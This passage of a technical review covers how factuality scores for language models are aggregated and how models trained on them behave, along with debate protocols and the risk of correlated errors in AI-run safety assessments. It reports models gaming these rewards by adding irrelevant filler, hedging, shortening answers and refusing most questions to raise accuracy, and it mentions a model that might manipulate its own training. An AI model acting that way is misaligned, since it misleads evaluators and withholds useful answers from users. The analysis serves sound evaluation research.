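For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. The conclusion is false only if at least 10 of the 40 are wrong. In the worst case, exactly 10 are wrong and nobody knows which. Each of the 40 then has a 25% chance of being wrong, while the conclusion is certain to be false, so ρ is 4. If the doubt about each study is 1%, the doubt about the conclusion is at most 4%.

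For an argument that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100. If exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion certainly fails. The protocol may therefore reject a long deductive argument even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't tell true arguments from false ones when they are this fragile.

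Several other conditions limit how useful the result would be in practice. The person's verdict in the last round has to be right, and training has to bring both models close to their best strategies. The amount of computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed reward can also be tiny. With ρ = 4 and five levels of splitting, it is 1/4⁶, or about 0.0002, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1. A training algorithm might have trouble detecting such a small advantage.

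The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects the definition and the proof. The theorem is still about idealized debaters, so it doesn't show that models trained this way would give honest answers.

### Ten papers with the same assumption

Many research conclusions rest on separate pieces of evidence instead of a chain of deductions. One high-stakes example is a developer's conclusion about whether its next model is safe, which may depend more and more on research done by AI agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that these agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

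Training on human approval tends to leave in place the errors that reviewers miss, and agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the error.

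Even when the assessment is split into smaller questions, experts dispute some of them, such as how much researchers can learn about the new model from an experiment on a *model organism*, a model they have deliberately given a flaw. A wrong answer to one of these questions could invalidate the whole assessment.

The answers are also hard to recombine, because they can depend on a shared assumption. In the earlier example, ten papers all find a new model safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. All ten might rely on the same theory of what drives AI behavior. Even if the chance that this theory is wrong accounts for only one of those ten percentage points, the probability that all ten are misleading is about 1%, which is 100 million times higher than if the chances were independent.

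Comparing the papers two at a time may not show how their errors are related. Suppose three papers each have a 50% chance of being wrong, and the number of wrong papers is always odd. Any two of them look independent, but all three are wrong 25% of the time instead of 12.5%. These relationships can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

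An assessor could simplify these relationships by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how uncertain statements depend on one another. These networks can represent a shared assumption only if someone has noticed it.

Shared errors have the opposite effect on a chain of deductions. If the judge's verdicts on the 100 steps are either all right or all wrong, the chance that they are all right is 99%, rather than the 37% it would be if the errors were independent. So assuming independence can make a judge look less reliable on a long argument than it is, and make a pile of similar papers look more convincing than it is.

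Prover–estimator debate deals with part of this problem, because its stability condition allows for errors that are related in any way. But it can't remove a shared doubt. If there is a 10% chance that all 60 drug studies share a fatal confound, the conclusion is at least 10% doubtful, regardless of the number of studies. The protocol also ends with a yes-or-no question that a person can answer correctly, whereas a safety assessment may end with probabilities that experts dispute.

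### When splitting is still worth it

Bowkis and colleagues still favor splitting when each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but the pieces may have to be much easier. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on a whole question and 97% of the time on each of ten pieces. If the errors are independent and the conclusion is right only when all ten verdicts are, splitting lowers the judge's accuracy to 74%. The judge would need to be right about 97.8% of the time on each piece to match the original 80%. If the conclusion can still be right when a few verdicts are wrong, lower accuracy on each piece would be enough.

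In fact-checking, splitting helped some verifiers and harmed others, depending on the size of the claims and whether each one came with its own evidence. *SoK* reaches a similar conclusion, and the research it surveys contains no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

Reducing a judgment is best justified when a program can settle what remains. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with data from company filings and uses software to check the arithmetic and logic. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. Similarly, when a critic pointed to one input on which a faulty program failed, the judge needed only a short calculation to reject the program.

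For research on AI safety, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that only experts can judge, and on finished research projects whose results the models haven't seen. Non-experts could judge some projects whole and others in pieces, and researchers could then compare both sets of verdicts with the known results.

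## How are claim verdicts combined into one score, and what does each formula reward?

Aggregation rules, the formulas that combine claim verdicts into one score, can rank the same answers in opposite orders. Suppose three models answer a doctor's question about Tolvexin:

- Answer A makes 5 claims, all supported.
- Answer B makes 40 claims, 34 of them supported.
- Answer C makes 40 claims, 38 of them supported. But 20 of the supported ones are *filler claims*, true statements that don't help answer the question, such as "A stroke is a medical condition."

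In the formulas below, n is the number of claims and S is the number of supported ones.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | S / n | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Precision with FActScore's length penalty | (S / n) × exp(1 − 10/n) if n ≤ 10, otherwise S / n | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| F1@K, with K = 32 | 2PR / (P + R), where P = S / n and R = min(S / K, 1) | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
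| All-or-nothing | 1 if S = n, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of these formulas depends on whether a claim is useful. If C's author replaced the filler with 20 true claims about Tolvexin's risks, C would be a much better answer, but all four scores would stay the same. If the author instead cut the filler, C would have 20 claims, 18 of them supported. Its precision would fall from 0.95 to 0.90 and its F1@32 from 0.97 to 0.69, well below B's.

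### Precision rewards saying little

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives every claim equal weight and scores an answer by its precision, the fraction of its claims that are supported. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer. A model that maximized precision would therefore state only the fact it was surest of.

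*FActScore* found that biographies were less accurate toward the end. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) confirms that longer answers have lower precision and attributes this mainly to models running out of facts they know well.

Precision can also reward refusing to answer, because *FActScore* averages only the answers a model gives. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies and scored 58.3% on the rest. Counting each refusal as 0 would lower its score to 50.0%. InstructGPT almost never refused, so its score would fall only from 42.5% to 42.3%.

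The length penalty is meant to discourage very short answers. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that without it, an answer with one correct fact would score 100% and beat a far longer answer that was 99% accurate. In the code that Min (2023) released, the penalty disappears at ten claims, or about two sentences, so it gives a model no reason to write more than that. The code also excludes answers with no claims from the average, so a model could raise its average by writing nothing instead of a biography with three true claims, which scores only 0.10.

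Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside the score. In their automated test, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision (73.1% and 71.6%), but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

### F1@K rewards reaching a quota

F1@K combines precision with a target of K supported claims. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the version in the table, where recall rises with each supported claim until there are K of them. Below that target, the formula simplifies to

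F1@K = 2S / (n + K)

Until an answer has K supported claims, adding a claim raises its expected F1@K score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. An answer that scores 0.80 gains, on average, from any claim with a better than 40% chance, so F1@K rewards guessing. Once the answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise any further and only precision matters, so the safest way to raise the score is to add filler.

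Rajendhran and colleagues define recall as min(n / K, 1), which counts unsupported claims too, so false claims can raise the score. With K = 32, an answer with ten true claims and no false ones scores 0.48. Adding eight false claims raises the score to 0.56, whereas the version in the table would lower it from 0.48 to 0.40.

### How K and the splitter can reverse a ranking

The choice of K can decide which answer wins:

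| Answer | K = 5 | K = 32 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| C without filler | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

A is first with K = 5 and last with K = 32. C without its filler also goes from beating B to losing to it.

Researchers have used very different values of K. *FactAlign* (2024) asks models for as many details as possible and reports F1@100. Rajendhran and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the models' responses, so adding a few models that make many claims could reverse the ranking of two others. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the behavior of models can't determine how many facts a good answer needs, since that depends on the question and how much detail the reader wants.

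The splitter determines n and S, so it can change which answer scores higher. Suppose one answer has two true sentences with one fact each and a false sentence with four wrong facts. Another has a true sentence with six facts and a false sentence with two wrong facts. If the splitter treats each sentence as a claim, the first answer scores higher, 0.67 to 0.50. If it separates every fact, the second scores higher, 0.75 to 0.33.

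This also happens in practice. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained one copy of a small Mistral model to write trivial biographies and another to write repetitive ones. The trivial biographies had higher precision with FActScore's splitting instructions (83.0% against 78.0%), but the repetitive ones scored higher with instructions that split the text more finely (78.1% against 75.9%).

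Changing the verifier can have the same effect. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) compares two of FActScore's original setups, which use the same splitter but different verifiers. GPT-4 scored 73.1% to ChatGPT's 71.6% in one setup, and 59.9% to ChatGPT's 60.4% in the other. The scores of the ten models listed were otherwise closely correlated across the two setups, so a large gap between two models is more trustworthy than a small one.

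### Removing duplicates and filler

Jiang and colleagues started from a Mistral model with a precision of 54.0%, so learning to write worse biographies raised the model's score by more than 20 points. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% after training on trivial biographies.

Their correction, Core, selects claims before the verifier sees them. It never keeps two claims if one implies the other, which removes most repetition. To identify trivial claims, it starts with a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "This person exists." It then gives each claim c the weight

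weight(c) = the smallest value of −ln P(c | h), over all statements h on the list

Here P(c | h) is a model's estimate of the claim's probability given the obvious statement. A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3. Core selects the compatible claims with the largest total weight and calculates precision on only those. It also requires most of the selected claims to follow from their source sentences, to keep the splitter from adding claims that the text doesn't make.

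With Core, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the trivial ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's trivial biographies fell to 0.7%. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in some biographies, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough additions, the corrupted biographies outscored the originals under FActScore, but never with Core. These tests show that Core resists two kinds of manipulation, but not that it scores ordinary text more accurately, because the researchers had no human scores for comparison.

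Core can also keep claims that are surprising but useless. "The Harlow study's lead author grew up in Leeds" gets a high weight because it doesn't follow from anything obvious, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to prescribe Tolvexin. Jiang and colleagues therefore allow a relevance filter, which sets a claim's weight to 0 if a model judges it irrelevant.

The human annotators for *FActScore* could also mark claims as irrelevant. They marked about 15% of PerplexityAI's claims this way, and the published scores count those claims as failures. The automated version labels claims only as true or false, so it doesn't penalize claims that are true but irrelevant.

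### One grave error among many true claims

The stroke memo, with 44 minor truths and a false conclusion, scored 0.98 when its verdicts were averaged and 0.99 on F1@32. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much such errors change scores on existing measures. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions, then removed or falsified the most important fact in each answer. On open-ended questions, average precision was 83.6% for the original answers, 83.6% when the fact was missing and 78.8% when it was false.

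All-or-nothing scoring rejects the memo, but it would also give 0 to a memo whose only mistake was the year a hospital opened. Lu and colleagues use this rule to decide whether a whole text is true. The rule favors short answers even more strongly than precision does. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims passes 90% of the time and one with 40 claims passes 45%. Adding a claim that isn't certain to be supported can only lower the expected score. The rule also gives the same score, 0, to an answer with one error and an answer in which everything is false.

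Importance weights are a compromise between these rules. *MAD-Fact* (2025) uses

weighted precision = (total weight of supported claims) / (total weight of all claims)

If the memo's conclusion has a weight of 20 and every other claim has a weight of 1, the memo scores 44/64, or 0.69. But its author can still dilute the error by adding another 44 minor true claims, which raises the score to 88/108, or 0.81.

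Wanner and colleagues avoid this by asking whether any *vital* claim is wrong, where a vital claim is one that GPT-4o considers critical to answering the question. For questions with a single answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system, they found at least one wrong vital claim in 45.0% of the original responses and 89.5% of the falsified ones, while precision fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. This measure still doesn't detect omissions. When the key fact was missing, the share of responses with a wrong vital claim fell slightly, to 42.2%, because an omitted fact can't be counted as wrong.

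Someone also has to choose the weights. Wanner and colleagues leave open where they should come from, but expect the right weights to depend on the reader and the question. In a biography, for example, it isn't obvious whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace. *DeepFact* (2026) uses a five-level scale to choose which claims to check, rather than to weight them, in research reports that may contain thousands. The highest level is for "backbone" claims that are essential to a report's thesis.

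### Recall against a list of facts

All the rules so far start from the claims an answer makes, so they miss omissions. To detect these, Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents on the question, extract a list of facts from them, and calculate the share that the answer covers. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question (r) and its importance to the topic (s). The weighted version is

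importance = α × (r − 1)/4 + β × (s − 1)/4

weighted recall = (total importance of covered facts) / (total importance of all listed facts)

where α and β set how much each rating counts. Suppose the list for the stroke memo contains the confound, with an importance of 1, and four minor facts with an importance of 0.25 each. A memo that covers only the minor facts has an ordinary recall of 0.80 and a weighted recall of 0.50.

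Only facts on the list raise recall, and a false claim lowers it only if it replaces one of them. A model that maximized recall would therefore make every claim it could. In Jafari and colleagues' tests on questions from the LongFact dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the most claims and had the highest recall of six models (44.4%) but the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same recall (42.6%) with about a third fewer claims, and it had the highest precision (38.6%), so length wasn't the only way to cover more facts.

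*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes missing facts from contradicted ones. If an answer agrees with six items on a checklist, contradicts one and omits three, its recall is 6/10. Its precision, calculated only on the items it addresses, is 6/7.

These measures can detect a missing fact only if it is on their lists. Jafari and colleagues take their list from retrieved documents, and Li and colleagues take theirs from facts that a model wrote and a verifier confirmed. If neither the documents nor the model mentions that most patients on Tolvexin had controlled blood pressure, a memo can omit that fact and still have perfect recall.

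The next table compares how the rules treat refusals, repeated or finely split claims, and the memo with 44 minor truths and a false conclusion. Splitting a true fact into several claims has the same effect as repeating it, unless a step like Core removes the overlap.

| Rule | Refusing to answer | Repeating or splitting a true claim | The memo with a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Usually left out of the average | Raises any score below 1 | 0.98 |
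| F1@32 | 0 | Raises any score below 1 | 0.99 |
| All-or-nothing | Needs a separate rule | No effect | 0 |
| Weighted precision | Needs a separate rule | Raises any score below 1, if each copy has weight | 0.69 if the conclusion has a weight of 20 |
| Recall against a list | 0 | No effect | Depends on whether the conclusion contradicts a listed fact |

### Guessing, abstaining and hedging

A model that isn't sure of a fact can guess, leave it out or express doubt. OpenAI researchers argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that maximizes its score never abstains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and lists GPQA, SWE-bench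 and Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

The OpenAI researchers propose stating a *confidence target* in the instructions, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident", and penalizing errors to match. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, the penalty that makes a target of t the break-even point is

penalty = t / (1 − t)

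With a target of 75%, an error loses 3 points. At exactly 75% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, so a model should answer only if it is more confident than that. With a target of 90%, an error loses 9 points. Stating the target matters because a doctor and a quiz player may want the same model to take different risks. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a way to train models to follow such targets, after an earlier method failed to produce different behavior for different targets.

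The same penalties can apply to claims. With a target of 75%, A scores 5, B scores 34 − 6 × 3 = 16, and C scores 38 − 2 × 3 = 32. With a target of 90%, A still scores 5, but B falls below it to 34 − 6 × 9 = −20, and C falls to 20. C stays in first place only because of its filler, without which it would score 18 − 2 × 9 = 0. Penalties for errors therefore discourage guessing but still reward filler, since stating an obvious truth carries almost no risk of a penalty.

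Hedging can let a model avoid these penalties. "Tolvexin lowers the risk of stroke" may be false, but "Tolvexin may lower the risk of stroke" is easy to support, and a rule that counts claims gives it as much credit as a supported confident claim. If the splitter drops the word "may", the verifier could penalize a cautious statement as if it were a confident one. VeriScore's instructions exclude hypotheticals, so a hedge could also keep a statement from being checked. A fairer rule would give less credit for a vague claim than for a specific one, and a larger penalty for a confident error than for a tentative one. To apply it, the checker would have to judge how much confidence the wording expresses.

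### Errors per claim and errors per response

Developers can report errors as a share of claims or as the share of responses with at least one error. If a fraction e of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, the share of responses with an error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If an older model makes 20 claims per response and 2% of them are wrong, 33% of its responses contain an error. If a newer model makes 60 claims per response and only 1% are wrong, 45% do. The developer could accurately report that the error rate per claim had halved, even though users would see flawed responses more often. Anyone comparing error rates in two models' system cards, where developers describe their safety tests, needs to know which rate each card uses and how long the responses were.

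Errors also tend to cluster, which lowers the share of responses that contain any. Suppose 100 responses contain 40 claims each, and 80 of the 4,000 claims are wrong. The error rate per claim is 2% whether the errors are all in two responses or spread across 80.

Wanner and colleagues' results show both effects. On open-ended questions, 82.7% of the vital claims in GPT-4o's original responses were supported, and the average response had about 11 of them. If the errors had been independent and evenly spread, about 88% of the responses would have contained at least one wrong vital claim. The actual share was 52.7%, which is much lower but still higher than a reader who saw only the 82.7% might expect.

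## What do models learn when they are trained on claim scores?

Judging by the scoring formulas, a model could raise its score without becoming more useful by writing less, refusing to answer, or adding filler. Researchers have since trained models on several of these formulas and observed all three behaviors, though not always under the formula that seemed most likely to cause them.

### Rewarding precision led to irrelevant facts

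Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 questions that another model had written to resemble real requests for factual information. They used a faster version of VeriScore to count the claims in each answer (n) and the supported ones (S). The full reward was

S / (n + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

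The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant, and uses an AI judge to compare the answer with one from the original model. The researchers trained the model with different parts of this reward and tested it on six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
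|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

This model made more supported claims than before, although a model that maximizes pure precision should say very little. The "+ 1" in the formula may help explain why. One true claim on its own earns only 0.5, while nine true claims earn 0.9. Adding a claim raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being supported exceeds S / (n + 1), so the model always gains by adding a claim it is sure of, and general statements are often the safest to add.

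In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The relevance term raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two. The effect of the detail term is less certain when its weight is small. Going from 30 to 38 supported claims added only about 0.002 to the model's reward, while the accompanying rise in precision added about 0.05. Chance differences between training runs could therefore explain some of the drop in win rate from 43.5% to 36.9%. With ten times the weight on detail, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, and its win rate fell below 50% again despite the relevance term.

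### Rewarding only error-free answers led to brevity

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded long answers with an all-or-nothing score, minus up to 0.2 for formatting problems and up to 0.2 for giving little information. They trained MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B on questions about long web documents and on trivia questions rewritten to be open-ended. They also trained them on short questions, with a small reward for admitting ignorance.

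Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct gives the number of correct claims per answer:

| Model and test | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, supplied documents | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
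| MiMo-7B, biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| MiMo-7B, supplied documents | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |

The training worked best on Qwen's biographies, where most of the original claims were wrong. On the other two tests, the models were mostly right before training, and they dropped many true claims along with the false ones. MiMo lost more than half of its correct claims on questions about supplied documents.

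Some of the improvement also came from refusals. The share of Qwen's biographies with no errors rose from 5% to 44%, but refusals count as error-free, and Qwen refused about 30% of the questions.

The penalty for uninformative answers was too weak to prevent this. A detailed answer could score at most 0.2 more than a bare one, so adding detail raised the expected score only if it lowered the chance of a flawless answer by less than 20 percentage points.

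Wang and colleagues tried two other corrections. In one, the model earned a bonus if an AI judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. This hardly increased the number of claims. They suspect the judge preferred the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors, even though they had told it to ignore accuracy. The other correction rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original did. Its answers got longer, but on all three tests they were less accurate than those from any other method compared.

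### One contradiction removes the whole reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, also used an all-or-nothing reward but reported much less damage. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on requests from real chatbot conversations. A larger model checked each whole answer against relevant web passages. The reward was 0 if anything in the answer contradicted the passages and 1 otherwise. An answer could still earn 1 if it made claims that the passages didn't mention, whereas Wang and colleagues required support for every claim.

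Across two tests of long answers, the share of Qwen3-8B's claims that were wrong fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6), so nearly everything it cut was wrong. However, biographies are a favorable test because the original model got most of the claims wrong. Wang and colleagues' Qwen model also kept its correct claims on biographies but lost many on LongFact.

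The model also learned to answer "I don't know." On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it did so 55% of the time, and wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When told to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

The reward alone would favor refusing every question, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and always earns 1. A separate penalty for drifting from the original model's behavior counteracts this. When the researchers made that penalty a third as strong, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. Wang and colleagues removed the penalty, which may be one reason their models cut so much.

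Chen, Asai and colleagues prefer the yes-or-no reward because it gives no partial credit. If an answer contains an error, changing its style or adding true statements can't raise its reward. They compared a model trained with this reward to one trained on VeriScore, using AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares chatbot answers with reference answers. The original model scored 54.7, the model trained with the yes-or-no reward 53.9, and the VeriScore-trained model 42.2. Training with the yes-or-no reward changed the average over ten tests of chat, knowledge, reasoning and coding from 61.6 to 62.2.

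However, the researchers stopped training if any of those ten scores fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why the skills were preserved. Their VeriScore reward also seems to have lacked the relevance term that worked well for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which would make it a weak competitor.

Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the verifier has to judge the whole answer and give no partial credit. A yes-or-no reward wasn't enough by itself, because quality still fell when they gave a reward of 1 to any answer with a VeriScore of at least 0.5. When they rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the model added true but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model learned the styles that scored well. Wang and colleagues found only small differences between rewarding precision and rewarding flawless answers, so the advantage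 of all-or-nothing rewards may depend on the rest of the training setup.

### Teaching a model which of its own ideas to trust

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, used claim scores to write training examples instead of using them as a reward. Their method works like this:

1. A model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. If enough are supported, the step gets the label "reliable".
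3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or softening anything that depends on an unreliable step.
4. The model learns to produce both the labeled reasoning and the rewritten answer.

The model can therefore consider a doubtful idea in its reasoning without including it in the answer. On average across five tests, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, while its recall against a target number of supported claims fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. Llama-3.1-8B's precision rose from 62.9% to 70.4%, and its recall rose from 67.7% to 79.0%.

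This method also made answers 56% to 63% shorter in tokens (the word fragments that models write in), depending on the size of the Qwen model. Some of the missing text was probably wrong or repetitive. But the answers may also have lost true claims, and recall doesn't count those beyond the target number. Luo and colleagues had an AI judge compare answers to general chat questions. It usually preferred their models' answers for fluency, coherence and accuracy, but the criteria didn't include whether an answer had enough detail.

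### What happened when other researchers repeated the training

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. FLAME and FactAlign learn from answers sorted by their claim scores. KnowRL and FAITH mainly use short questions with known answers.

| Method | Published result | Repeated result |
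|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Biography precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% | It rose from 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FLAME | 51.2% win rate against ordinary training | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100 rose by 24.8 points | It fell by 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted short questions rose from 1.9% to 4.6% | It rose from 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FAITH | Precision on short questions rose by 1.2 points | It rose by 0.3 points |

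These repetitions differed from the original experiments. The run of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method used about a tenth of the original training and changed only a small set of added parameters, so it is weak evidence about what full training would do. The FactAlign run left out general-purpose data that the original had used, and the released FactAlign model did beat its starting point by 2.7 points. FLAME's improvement in factual precision also held up, but its claim of no loss in helpfulness did not.

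KnowRL's accuracy rose only because its model refused more questions and the accuracy formula leaves out refusals. The released model declined 93% of 500 questions, compared with 10% for the model it started from, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. KnowRL's reward for correctness gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 points on average, so declining earns more whenever p is below two-thirds. Several of the repeated training runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of questions, although a run that followed the published procedure did not.

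Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and gave every version the same tests. None clearly improved on the original model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its biographies were only about three words long. They became that short during an earlier training stage, in which the model imitated short answers, so the reward probably wasn't the cause. The method by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues raised F1@20 on biographies by 0.017 when irrelevant claims were excluded, but the gain was no longer statistically significant at K = 23.

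The methods that wrote at length each included filler in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies, or about two-fifths. This is probably an overestimate, because two of the researchers checked a sample of claims and confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels.

Training may not have caused most of this filler, since the untrained model wrote it too. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies by 6.8 points, compared with 4.1 points for the version trained with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward. But filler did score well under that reward. When Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained without the relevance term wrote that it didn't know him and described what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 for factuality. Including the relevance term would have changed little, because it added at most 0.1.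 A real biography with 60% precision would have scored only about 0.7 even with the full relevance bonus.

Luo and colleagues also retrained models with the VeriScore and yes-or-no rewards to compare these rewards with their own method. Qwen3-8B's average precision rose from 60.2% to only 60.3% with VeriScore and 62.7% with the yes-or-no reward. On biographies, the yes-or-no reward slightly lowered precision, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a large improvement for the same model. This difference suggests that the gains depend heavily on details of the training. It doesn't refute the original result, because researchers proposing a new method have less reason to tune the old ones.

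### What a win rate adds to claim scores

A judge that compares two whole answers sees the question, so it can notice when an answer is off-topic or too thin, which VeriScore can't do. The second trained model in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' table does extremely well on precision and number of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers 63% of the time. Li and colleagues found a similar conflict when they trained Qwen2.5-14B only to make claims that a reward model rated as true. On LongFact, precision rose from 68.5% to 79.3%, but the win rate against the original model was 36.8%.

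A high win rate doesn't show that answers became more accurate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, with the similar Qwen2.5-32B. GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time, although QwQ's precision was 38.3% and Qwen2.5's was 51.4%. Li and colleagues also trained a model solely to match a checklist of facts. It won 81.5% of comparisons with the original model on Factory, a set of difficult questions, even though its precision fell from 31.4% to 26.6% and its recall hardly changed.

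Win rates also don't show why a judge preferred an answer. Adding a reward for the number of claims lowered the win rate in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment, but the win rate on LongFact rose from 29.6% to 70.3% when Li and colleagues added such a reward to their FActScore-based reward. The two experiments used different models, questions and judging setups, so it isn't clear whether the judge in Li and colleagues' experiment valued the extra facts or just preferred longer answers.

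The check is also less independent when the training rewards winning comparisons. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used the small Llama model as the judge during training and GPT-4o for the final test, which shows that the trained model hadn't just learned to write answers that one judge prefers. But the two judges may share preferences, and no people rated the answers.

The win rate for their best reward averaged 54.4% but varied widely across the six sets. The model won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies, and between 47.1% and 52.8% on the other four.

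## Do yes-or-no rubrics written for each task capture overall quality?

A rubric's yes-or-no criteria come from the task, so unlike claim checking, they can catch omissions. For example, the stroke memo fails the criterion "explains that most patients on the drug already had controlled blood pressure". Criteria can also cover qualities that no single claim has, such as putting urgent advice first.

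Training on rubrics makes answers more complete. But in two experiments from 2026, AI judges that didn't see the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

### How a checklist becomes a reward

Developers usually give each criterion a weight and have an AI judge decide whether the output meets it. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. This is the same formula as weighted precision, with criteria in place of claims.

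*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq at first.

The table applies their criteria and training weights to two invented answers. Answer A calculates the 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, but shows no calculation.

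| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
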